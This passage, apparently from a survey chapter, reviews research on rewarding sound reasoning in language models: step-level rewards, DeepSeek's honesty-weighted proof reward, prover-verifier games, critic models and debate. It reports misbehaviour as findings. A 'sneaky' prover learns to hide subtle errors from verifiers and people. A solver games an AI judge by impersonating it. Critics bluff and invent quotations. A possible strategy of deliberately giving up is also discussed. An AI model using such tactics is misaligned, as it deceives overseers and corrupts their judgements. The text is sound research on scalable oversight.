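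People then checked the steps behind 200 right answers from each model.

| What the model learned from | What picked the solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Its own solutions with right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
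| Its own solutions, chosen by the outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Step reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The first two models got about the same number of answers right, but the one trained only on outcomes made a mistake in the steps leading to nearly twice as many of those answers. In one case it stated that "there are 2 days in a day" but still correctly found that a character uses 12 face masks every two days. The figures in the last column are rough because annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% is the average of 7.9%, the share where both annotators saw an error, and 31.7%, the share where at least one did.

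Human labels on steps added little. The outcome reward model agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognise a correct step more easily than it can work out the final answer internally, so the reward model learned to check steps without step labels. They warn that this may apply only to maths, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer.

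In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI collected step labels on a much larger scale, with about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to competition problems. A positive step had to be correct, reasonable, easy to verify and a move towards the solution. A neutral step met the first three conditions but made no progress, and any other step was negative. Labellers knew the right final answer but had no reference solution, so that they wouldn't favour one method. Before starting, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. The researchers kept checking their work and removed people whose quality slipped.

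Most of the labelled solutions had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current reward model. A reward model most needs to be trained on plausible failures like these. In a simulation, each label was about 2.6 times as useful when solutions were chosen this way rather than at random.

The reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied these together to score a solution. Ten steps at 0.95 each give 0.60, while nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.10 give 0.09, so a single bad step is enough to give a solution a low score. The best step-trained model picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. It did so for 72.9% of more than 200 questions from recent science and maths exams, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3% for a majority vote.

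The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the team also ran a controlled comparison in which the large step-trained model labelled solutions in place of humans. Small reward models trained on its step labels beat those trained on outcome labels for the same solutions. Outcome labels from the large model also worked better than those from an automatic check of the final answer, probably because the check accepted solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

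Lightman and colleagues believe the two studies are consistent, since in their data a small set of step labels did about as well as a large set of outcome labels. When both kinds of label covered the same solutions, step labels did better at every scale they tried. They scored reward models by how often the chosen solution had the right answer, and they did not train the model that wrote the solutions. Their result therefore shows that human step labels produce a better reward model, but not that a policy trained on that reward model reasons better, which is closer to what Uesato's team measured.

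Human labels are expensive at this scale, so later researchers looked for replacements. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes methods that construct step labels automatically or obtain them from formal verification tools. It also argues that a policy can game a learned judge of steps just as it can game a learned judge of answers.

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) trained small models on different mixtures of process and outcome rewards. A mixture of 90% process and 10% outcome produced the most valid reasoning, but its validity score was only 0.60, so many solutions still contained contradictions, invalid transformations or unsupported jumps. Rewarding only the process gave the highest share of right answers on the first attempt, 64%, up from 33% before training.

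### Right answers with bad reasoning in newer models

On harder problems, lucky answers are more common than Uesato's team expected. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model only on whether its final answers were right, then had people read its solutions to competition problems. They sorted the flawed reasoning behind right answers into six types. Sometimes the model tested a formula on a few numbers and concluded that it held for all numbers. Other times it assumed without proof that a triangle was equilateral, which happened to give the right answer. One type resembles simplifying 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes.

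One type of flaw, which Mang and colleagues call a miracle step, is a sudden jump to the correct result after a derivation that leads nowhere. To find out where such results come from, they made the model answer without any reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. The model may have remembered these answers from its training text, though the evidence is only a correlation. An outcome reward gives a remembered correct answer with an invented derivation the same score as a correct answer the model worked out.

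Mang's team then replaced the outcome reward with a score from 0 to 10 for the whole solution, given by a second model using criteria written for each problem. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Minor errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the team attributes to longer and more detailed solutions. On AIME 2024, an American contest, the share of problems with at least one correct and soundly reasoned solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

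That last comparison relies on Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge the reasoning, and the same model wrote the criteria and supplied the scores used to train the reward model. Gemini's verdicts matched experts' well and showed no bias towards the newly trained model. However, the comparison counts a problem as solved if any of 1,024 attempts passes, so even rare mistakes by the judge matter. If 100 attempts reach the right answer by flawed reasoning and the judge has an independent 2% chance of wrongly accepting each one, the chance that it accepts at least one is 87%. The fall in miracle steps is safer evidence, because it doesn't depend on the best of many attempts.

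Larger models had the same problem in 2025. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 judges with olympiad backgrounds grade more than 5,000 proofs by leading models. On problems with a numerical answer, requiring a valid proof as well as the right answer lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by about 8% and that of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30%, although their scores for answers alone were similar. The models also rarely admitted that they could not solve a problem. They did so in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, and o3 wrote all but five of those 114.

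### Rewarding a proof and an honest assessment of it

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek designed a reward to address both of these problems. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, they trained a model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical language, where there is often no final answer to check. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had an earlier model write proofs, and had mathematicians score a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a generally sound one with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and one with a fatal error or serious gap got 0.

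They next trained a verifier, which reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it a score. If s is the experts' score and s′ the verifier's, the verifier's reward was

1 − |s′ − s|

provided its report followed the required format. This reward has a hole in it. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because it divides by a quantity that might be zero. A verifier that overlooks the division, complains about a gap that doesn't exist and gives the proof 0 still earns the full reward. It has produced a correct verdict with a false justification, which is the very fault it was supposed to catch in proofs.

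Shao and colleagues fixed this problem with a second check. Experts graded the verifier's reports on whether the faults they named were real and justified the score, and another model was trained to predict those grades. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the predicted grade, so it received little reward for a report with invented faults, even when the score was right. The average grade for reports on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. The model that produced these grades also supplied part of the training reward, so some of the rise may reflect the verifier learning to write what that model graded highly.

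The last stage trained the model that writes proofs, called the generator. Left to itself, it tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. During training it therefore had to follow each proof with an assessment in the verifier's format, including a score. Its reward was

0.76 × P + 0.24 × (1 − |c − P|) × M

where P is the verifier's score for the proof, c is the score the generator claimed, and M is the grade for the accuracy of its assessment. A response in the wrong format earned nothing.

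| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Claims 0 and describes the real flaw | 0.24 |
| 0 | Claims 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Claims 0.5 and describes the real errors | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | Claims 1 | 0.38 to 0.50 |
| 1 | Claims 1 and explains why | 1 |
| 1 | Claims 0 | 0.76 |

The generator gets a reward of 0.24 for admitting a fatal flaw in its proof and nothing for hiding it, so it no longer benefits from bluffing. The weights also make the quality of the proof count for more than honesty about it, so a nearly complete proof that the generator overrates still gets a higher reward than a hopeless one that it describes honestly. The best strategy is usually to find and repair any flaw before answering.

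The formula doesn't require the generator to report how sure it is. If a proof is either perfect or fatally flawed, and the generator can give an accurate account of whichever it believes, claiming 1 earns more on average whenever the proof is more than 50% likely to be perfect. A generator that is 60% sure the proof is perfect should therefore make the same claim as one that is 99% sure.

On very hard problems, the generator could in theory earn more reward by giving up than by trying. If it writes an obviously broken proof and honestly scores it 0, it earns a safe 0.24. A serious attempt with a 10% chance of success, which the generator assesses correctly 60% of the time, earns an average of 0.076 + 0.144 = 0.22. Nothing in the published results suggests that the model learned to give up in this way, but developers copying the design should check for it.

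As the generator improved, its errors became harder to spot, and the verifier needed new training data. The team had the verifier write many reports on each new proof and checked the faults they named. If enough of the reports giving the lowest score were confirmed, the proof got that score. If no fault was confirmed, it got a perfect score of 1. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. The scores matched experts' judgments in spot checks, but a flawed proof would enter the training data labelled as perfect if every report missed the flaw.

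The finished model fully solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest on which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded the proofs. These results took a lot of computing, with 64 candidate proofs per problem, 64 reports on each, and up to 16 rounds of revision. On problems it failed to solve, the model usually identified the real faults in its own proofs, which the models in the Open Proof Corpus almost never did.

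Shao's team did not train a comparison model without the honesty term or without the check for invented faults, so nobody knows how much each contributed. AI mathematics has since moved well beyond contests. By late 2026, AI systems had proved long-standing open conjectures, and several of the proofs had versions that a program such as Lean could check line by line. A formal check removes the risk that a learned verifier will accept a bad step, though someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended one.

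For proofs in ordinary language, the verifier's errors limit how reliable the reward is. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), an AI grader's average grades correlated with human experts' at 0.96 and 0.93 on two sets of problems, but the paper still recommends human checks on individual proofs. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that such graders give too much credit to proofs that have the expected sections and lemmas, and that they treat a false claim that ruins the whole method as a missing detail. Training a generator against such a grader would encourage more of these plausible-looking proofs.

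Models may also be worst at judging work like their own. Dekoninck's team found that o3 judged its own proofs correctly 76.9% of the time, but other models' proofs about 85–88% of the time. DeepSeek started its generator from a copy of its verifier, so the two could easily miss the same errors.

### Whether outcome rewards improve reasoning anyway

Rewarding steps separately would be unnecessary if rewarding right answers also taught sound reasoning. A team led from Microsoft Research Asia argues that it does (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*). The team assumes that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. If so, sound solutions receive more reward on average, and training should make them more common.

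Suppose, for example, that 40% of a model's attempts at a problem are soundly reasoned, and that sound attempts get the right answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 30%. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.54. The training algorithm subtracts this average from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation, which is about 0.50. Sound attempts then score +0.72 on average and flawed ones −0.48, so training shifts the model towards sound reasoning.

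The result holds only on average. A flawed attempt that happens to get the right answer scores +0.92, the same as a sound one, and such attempts make up a third of the right answers. The pressure towards sound reasoning also weakens when flawed attempts are often right. If they were right 85% of the time, sound attempts would average only +0.09 and flawed ones −0.06. If remembered answers made flawed attempts right more often than sound ones, training would favour bad reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues accept that their assumption can fail in this way.

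The Microsoft-led team tested the idea on a puzzling result from earlier work. Models trained with outcome rewards do better on a first attempt, but the original model often catches up if both get enough tries, which suggested that training adds no new ability. The team counted a try as successful only if the answer was right and the reasoning was sound. By that measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on outcomes stayed ahead of its original version on the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests, even with 1,024 tries each. The 2025 contest took place after the original model's training data ended, so memorized answers are unlikely to explain the gap on that contest.

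The evidence is good but not decisive. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning, and accepting the best of 1,024 tries has the same problem as Mang's experiment. The team reduced this problem by judging each solution several times, and the advantage remained even when a solution had to pass every time. The advantage was less clear on two easier sets of problems, and there was none on a set with many physics questions.

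In their own training run, the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose from the first steps. But after 180 steps, when the model got nearly all the easier training questions right, a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. This fits the calculation above. Flawed reasoning often leads to the right answer on easy questions, so the reward can do little more to correct it.

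In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argued that the steps of a solution can improve without the whole solution becoming valid. After training a very small model on GSM8K, they found fewer errors in its individual steps. The distinction is useful, but the evidence is weak. Their AI judge classified errors correctly only 57.8% of the time. They also counted steps as coherent only when the final answer was right, so the original model scored 0% by definition on problems that only the trained model solved.

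Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with outcome rewards on 40 tasks, including geometry, puzzles and manipulating grids of numbers. To test whether the written reasoning was sufficient, they deleted the answer from it and asked GPT-4o mini to work it out twice, once with the question and once from the reasoning alone. The reasoning passed if the two answers matched.

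Sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks, and a separate measure of whether the model relied on its written reasoning at all fell on 19. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. In geometry, the model learned to write out slopes, line equations and the point where the lines intersected. On grid tasks, its answers often improved while its written reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

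Good reasoning could fail the sufficiency test if it refers to the question without repeating its numbers, even though a rater would see the question. But Yu and colleagues also trained the model to answer with no reasoning, and it did as well or better that way on the tasks where both measures ended near zero. The model evidently did not need the reasoning on those tasks to earn the reward.

This largely reconciles the two sides. On hard competition problems, a model can rarely reach the answer without working through the steps, so rewarding answers also improves the steps. When it can reach the answer another way, the outcome reward does almost nothing to improve the steps it writes. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) is more sceptical, concluding that even in arithmetic, outcome training changes the model's final output without changing how it internally represents reasoning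 errors.

Yu's team found two remedies that require fairly few resources. One was to train on a small set of good worked examples before reinforcement learning. The other was to add their two measures to the reward, which improved the reasoning without reducing accuracy. A developer who wants justification as well as right answers therefore has good reason to reward justification directly.

### Subjects without agreed standards of proof

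Mathematics is an unusually favourable case for human grading. Judges in the Open Proof Corpus agreed on 90.4% of the proofs that two of them graded. If their errors were independent, each judge was wrong about 5% of the time. OpenAI's contractors agreed on 73% of their comparisons of ordinary answers, which gives an error rate of about 16% by the same formula. That estimate assumes every comparison had a correct choice, but some of the disagreements were surely matters of taste.

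Labels on reasoning steps seem to be least reliable outside maths. *PRO-Step* (2026) trained a step reward model for answering questions with retrieved documents. The researchers compared its training labels with a frontier model's, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.82 for final answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for steps of pure reasoning. The label for a reasoning step depended on whether it provided useful new information, which the researchers call inherently subjective. Only 10% of the steps compared were pure reasoning, so the 0.12 figure is imprecise, but accurate labels matter most for these steps when the aim is to reward justification.

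A developer can make labels more consistent by narrowing what counts as a good step. *VersaPRM* (2025), which extended step labels to several subjects, required a good step to be verifiable from common knowledge, a simple calculation or a quick reference. A true step still counted as bad if it took extensive effort to check. The rule favours reasoning that readers can follow, but a policy trained on it might avoid the detailed evidence that difficult questions require.

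Logic puzzles are closer to maths, because software can check a formal argument. *VeriLogic* (2026) rewards a submitted proof separately from the final answer, and it doesn't treat a failure to prove or disprove a statement as proof that the statement is undecided. Its checks don't cover every step the model writes in ordinary language.

Most subjects also differ from maths in that their answers depend on outside evidence. DeepSeek's grading instructions require the generator to prove any result it cites from a paper, so everything the verifier needs is on the page. Doctors and historians can't work that way. An answer about whether a drug prevents strokes has to rely on trials that neither the model nor the rater can repeat, and each step may be reasonable even if the trials are poor. A verifier for such answers would need the sources, and experts would have to agree on how much weight to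 give each one.

The check for invented faults should transfer more easily than the 0, 0.5 and 1 scores. Suppose a critic objects that an answer relies on a trial that excluded patients over 75. Experts might disagree about how much this weakens the conclusion, but anyone with the trial report can check whether the trial excluded those patients. A reward could therefore require criticisms to be factually correct even if specialists haven't yet agreed on a standard for judging the whole argument.

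## Rewarding answers that survive a check

DeepSeek's proof verifier was about as capable as the model whose proofs it graded, so it could accept arguments many readers couldn't follow. A developer can use a checker much weaker than the model, so that the model gets more reward for answers a less capable reader can check. Researchers call this quality legibility. Weak checkers are easy to fool, so most of these designs also include an opponent that either tries to get wrong answers past the checker or points out faults in the answers.

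### Two provers and a small verifier

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained a large OpenAI model to solve school maths problems in a form that a much smaller model could check. They call the large model the prover and the small one the verifier. The verifier scores how likely a solution is to be correct. In the ideal case, the pair meets two conditions:

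- **Completeness:** for every problem, the prover writes a correct solution and the verifier accepts it.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

A verifier that accepted everything would fail on soundness, and one that rejected everything would fail on completeness. Real models can't meet either condition perfectly, so the team looked for a prover whose answers were usually correct and accepted, and a verifier that was hard to fool.

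Testing soundness requires attempts to fool the verifier, so the team trained the prover to play two roles, with a prompt specifying which one. The prover earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier in the helpful role, and for incorrect solutions that convinced it in the "sneaky" role.

In each round of training, the team first trained the verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones, then kept it fixed while the prover learned both roles by reinforcement learning. They reset both models to their original weights before the next round. The only change between rounds was that the verifier's training data included solutions from earlier provers, so each new verifier learned from the errors that had fooled the previous one.

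In theory, the prover's reward must follow two rules. A solution that fits the role always earns more than one that doesn't, however convincing either is. Among solutions that fit the role, the more convincing one earns more. Kirchner and colleagues proved that an idealised game with these rules has a stable outcome exactly when completeness and soundness hold, but the proof does not guarantee that training will reach it.

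The reward that worked best in practice breaks the first rule. It compares each solution's verifier score with the average score of other attempts at the same problem in the same role.

| Solution | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 0.5 above average | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, 0.5 above average | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Correct or wrong, below average | −1 | −1 |

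A helpful prover therefore gets a lower reward for a correct solution that the verifier rates as unconvincing than for a wrong one that it rates as mildly convincing. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but the helpful and sneaky provers then developed such distinct styles that a tiny classifier could tell them apart. They suspect that the verifier learned to recognise the sneaky style instead of checking the maths.

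### What happened to the solutions

For comparison, the team trained the prover only to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct. They were slower and less accurate with these solutions than with the original model's, especially on problems the trained model couldn't reliably solve, where readers most need to be able to check the work.

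The helpful prover's solutions stayed readable. From round to round, it solved more problems, and contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they judged them about as well as the original model's, although the prover was now much better at maths. In the main study, 75 contractors made nearly 16,000 judgements. Each saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions, so approving more of them would not have raised their accuracy. This result is better than that of the disputed programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, where training raised approval without making answers more correct.

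The readable prover still solved fewer problems than the one trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives accuracies of 60% for the readable prover and 80% for the other. The gap may be larger than it has to be, because the prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it to the reader.

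The verifier's size also mattered. Training worked well when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's pretraining compute. With a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and produced gibberish. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover's solutions were accurate but illegible, and the verifier did not become harder to fool over the rounds. The team did not tune the settings for every size, so these limits are rough. But they suggest that the verifier has to be strong enough to follow a clear explanation but too weak to follow an unclear one.

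### Why it matters that people missed the sneaky errors

In early rounds, the sneaky prover's solutions often contained several obvious mistakes. Its later solutions tended to have a single small flaw but were otherwise sound. In one problem, Tom and Jerry split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, with paint at $50 a gallon and each gallon covering 400 square feet. The prover divided 1,150 by 400 and got 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it calculated that they needed four gallons instead of three and that each owed $100 instead of $75. Every other step was right. As training continued, contractors became worse at judging such solutions.

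This decline matters because the small verifier is meant to stand in for a person. If the sneaky prover had only learned to exploit quirks of the verifier, people would have caught its errors as easily as before. Instead they found it harder, which suggests that small models and hurried people overlook some of the same things. That makes it more plausible that solutions written for the verifier will also suit people.

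It also shows a danger. Only the verifier learned from each round's deceptive solutions, so the game made the verifier harder to fool but not the people. The helpful and sneaky provers were a single network with different prompts. The known right answers in the reward kept the helpful role accurate, and without them the reward would have favoured persuasion alone. Training provers only to convince the verifier, while still retraining the verifier on known answers, did not significantly improve how well people judged the results.

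The evidence about sneaky solutions is much weaker than the evidence about helpful ones. It comes from a pilot in which ten people had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. Practice should have improved their judgement, but fatigue could explain why it declined. Kirchner and colleagues describe the pilot as potentially flawed, and the main study did not include sneaky solutions.

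The method also needs the correct answers during training, and the team tested it on only one kind of problem. For questions without known answers, developers would have to hope that the model's habit of writing checkable solutions carries over from maths.

### Separating the answer from its explanation

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the legibility tax by dividing the work between two models. They first trained a solver solely for correctness. They then trained a translator to rewrite the solver's solution, without changing the answer, so that a small verifier could check it. A sneaky version of the translator received the correct answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one.

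The translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and only 22.3% for a prover trained in the ordinary game. That gap probably exaggerates the benefit of splitting the work, because the ordinary prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, which Kim and Lee note could be another main cause of its low score. The solver and translator were also versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, a small model from 2023.

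Kim and Lee did not test whether the translations were easier for people to check. They report only that the text generally became shorter and more structured. They call a translation faithful if it keeps the solver's answer, but it may still not be a faithful justification, because the translator can present a tidy argument unrelated to how the solver reached that answer.

The translator must also keep the solver's answer when it is wrong. In that case, translations that the verifier finds more convincing than average lose up to about 1.7 points, given how Kim and Lee scaled the scores, and less convincing ones lose 2 points. The translator therefore has little incentive to make the solver's error easy to see. Readers would need to know whether a clear explanation makes them better at rejecting wrong answers or just more willing to accept them.

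Another approach is to measure legibility directly. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave small models the first part of a larger model's reasoning and recorded how often the small models went on to solve the problem. They repeated this with longer and longer portions and called the average success rate "transfer utility". Their data covered about 84,000 pieces of reasoning by 12 open models on maths, law-school logic puzzles and graduate-level science.

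The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 81% of the problems but came 11th of 12 on transfer utility. More accurate models tended to have somewhat lower transfer utility (a correlation of −0.39). But Kimi-K2-Thinking did well on both, tying for third in accuracy at 70% and coming first on transfer utility.

Roytburg and colleagues also asked small models to judge whether reasoning was correct. On maths, the small models raised fewer false alarms when the reasoning came from a model with high transfer utility. On the science questions, this relationship disappeared once the team accounted for length. A small model can redo a calculation, but clear writing doesn't help it verify a fact it doesn't know.

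Ordinary reward models are unlikely to encourage this kind of legibility. On problems that all 12 models solved, three reward models' scores were almost unrelated to transfer utility. Developers could reward transfer utility directly, but a policy might then earn the reward by stating the answer in the first sentence. Roytburg and colleagues therefore also measured whether the help was spread evenly through the reasoning. They tested small models as readers, not people, who may lack the patience for the long reasoning that tended to score well.

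### Critics that point out faults to raters

A developer can help the rater check an answer instead of changing how the answer is written. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to point out problems in code written by ChatGPT. Each criticism quotes a passage and explains what is wrong with it.

Raters may struggle to judge a critique if they don't know whether the code is wrong. OpenAI's contractors therefore inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, described each bug, and checked that an existing critic model missed it at least some of the time. They ranked several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used the rankings to train the critic with RLHF. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover could supply such errors, so developers wouldn't have to pay people to invent them.

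CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves. Those contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring ChatGPT errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

The critic also invented faults and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and made fewer false or trivial complaints than the critic alone. They often deleted the critic's comments and less often added their own.

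Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off by generating many critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + k × number of passages criticised

A larger k favours critiques that raise more points. Nobody knows which setting is best for producing training data. A missed bug lets a wrong answer earn reward, while an invented bug may lead a rater to reject a good answer.

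The critic also found problems in answers that had already passed a human check. The team ran it on ChatGPT training data that a rater had marked "flawless" and showed contractors the answers it criticised, along with its critiques. In 24% of these cases, contractors said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered their rating. When a second person rated flawless answers without a critique, only 6% got similarly low ratings. Most of this data was not code, so the critic's skill seems to extend to other tasks. But the two groups of answers weren't comparable, since the first contained only answers the critic had criticised, and some contractors may have believed a false criticism.

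McAleese and colleagues did not train a policy on ratings made with the critic's help. They assume that catching more bugs leads to better training data and a better model, but warn that a critic could introduce consistent biases.

Some checks may be more accurate without a human rater. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a model was more accurate than every form of human rating when it was confident, but less accurate than people when it wasn't. The researchers tested nine kinds of AI assistance on 611 examples where the model's confidence was 75% or lower. A developer could reserve raters' time for cases where the model is unsure, provided its confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, as it was in that study.

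### Debate in front of human judges

A critic shows the rater only objections, whereas in a debate two models argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train models on questions that people can't judge alone. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than a true one when an equally capable opponent could expose its flaws.

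Early tests with people had mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer difficult questions about long stories. In a 2023 study where the debaters could see the story but the judge could not, debate beat consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer that may be wrong. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that this advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the source. Some of the earlier benefit may therefore have come from the debaters finding evidence for the judge.

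In a newer study by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the judges had no hidden source to rely on. Across five experiments, 507 people each read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 about a technology unfamiliar to most of the public, such as mirror life, and chose between a true statement and a false one. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic.

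Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The researchers consider the single adviser a rough model of ordinary human feedback, where a rater hears only one side.

The improvement is evidence for debate, but the final accuracy is low for a choice between two statements. The percentages fit a group of 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. If there were 92 judges, the final result isn't clearly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues say the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that increase was not statistically significant. Combining several judges' answers by weighted voting worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

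AI judges benefited less consistently from the debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read them. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. A developer who plans to replace human judges with models can't assume that debate will help humans and models equally.

Elasky and colleagues looked for cases where a critic helps an AI judge. A strong model attempted programming problems or visual logic puzzles and defended its answer. In the debate version, a second copy of the model decided whether it agreed and argued for its view. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct.

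The critic helped in three of five model pairings, raising accuracy by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives correct and incorrect answers equal weight. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting wrong answers 7 to 10 points less often. Accepting wrong answers is the error that matters most when trying to reward justification, because it reinforces the policy's flawed reasoning.

In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. The judge also tended to summarise the critic's objection and treat it as evidence without checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer can test for both problems before training. Further exchanges after the first critique made no measurable difference, so one critique may provide most of the benefit.

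### Training against a critic

Most of these experiments tested whether a debate improves a judge's verdict. A training reward is harder to get right, because the policy keeps adapting to whatever earns approval. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first to show that training models to debate could make judges more accurate. The models argued for assigned answers to questions about long texts, so the experiment did not test whether models would choose better answers themselves.

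Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A Gemini 2.5 Flash model wrote solutions to competition-style maths problems, and a weaker model, Flash Lite, judged whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, the Flash model also learned to write a short critique of each solution, which the judge read before deciding. The judge voted eight times. If six votes favoured the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, not to calculate either reward.

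Without a critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge. It wrote commentary that impersonated the judge or a critic, used authoritative language, and declared problems flawed. By 30% of the way through training, the impersonation appeared in about 90% of solutions, and later it appeared in almost all of them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge's approval kept rising while the solver's accuracy fell.

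With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. The peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between those two. This stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

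Part of the stability may come from slower learning. To keep the two roles balanced, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's and trained the solver on only half of each batch. A solver that changes more slowly will take longer to discover how to fool the judge. The higher peak is harder to explain this way, though the team admits that it overstated its statistical confidence in that difference.

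The critic's prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but it earned a higher reward when the judge rejected them. Suppose a solution is correct and seven of the judge's eight votes accept it. A critic that concedes earns 0.125, while one that uses a false objection to get two more votes against the solution earns 0.375. Late in training, the critic rarely conceded. It pointed out real gaps, but it also objected to trivial ambiguities in how problems were worded.

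In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won nearly every time. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. With a weaker judge, the critic often bluffed by inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the solver had misread the problem. In those runs, a rebuttal from the solver helped the judge, although the solver used capital letters and accusations.

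One remedy would be to reward the critic only for real faults, as DeepSeek did with the second check on its proof verifier. The DeepMind team similarly used known answers to reward a critic for leading the judge to the right verdict, but the critic improved only slowly. It could learn to recognise wrong solutions fairly well when rewarded for that alone, so the hard part was persuading the judge.

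Two simpler changes failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better led to faster reward hacking than judging one at a time, because the judge's choice depended on things other than correctness. Ordinary preference data also comes from comparing answers, so it may have the same problem. Asking the solver to write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and its accuracy later fell more steeply than the baseline's. Making solutions look easier to check may not help much if the judge can still be fooled.

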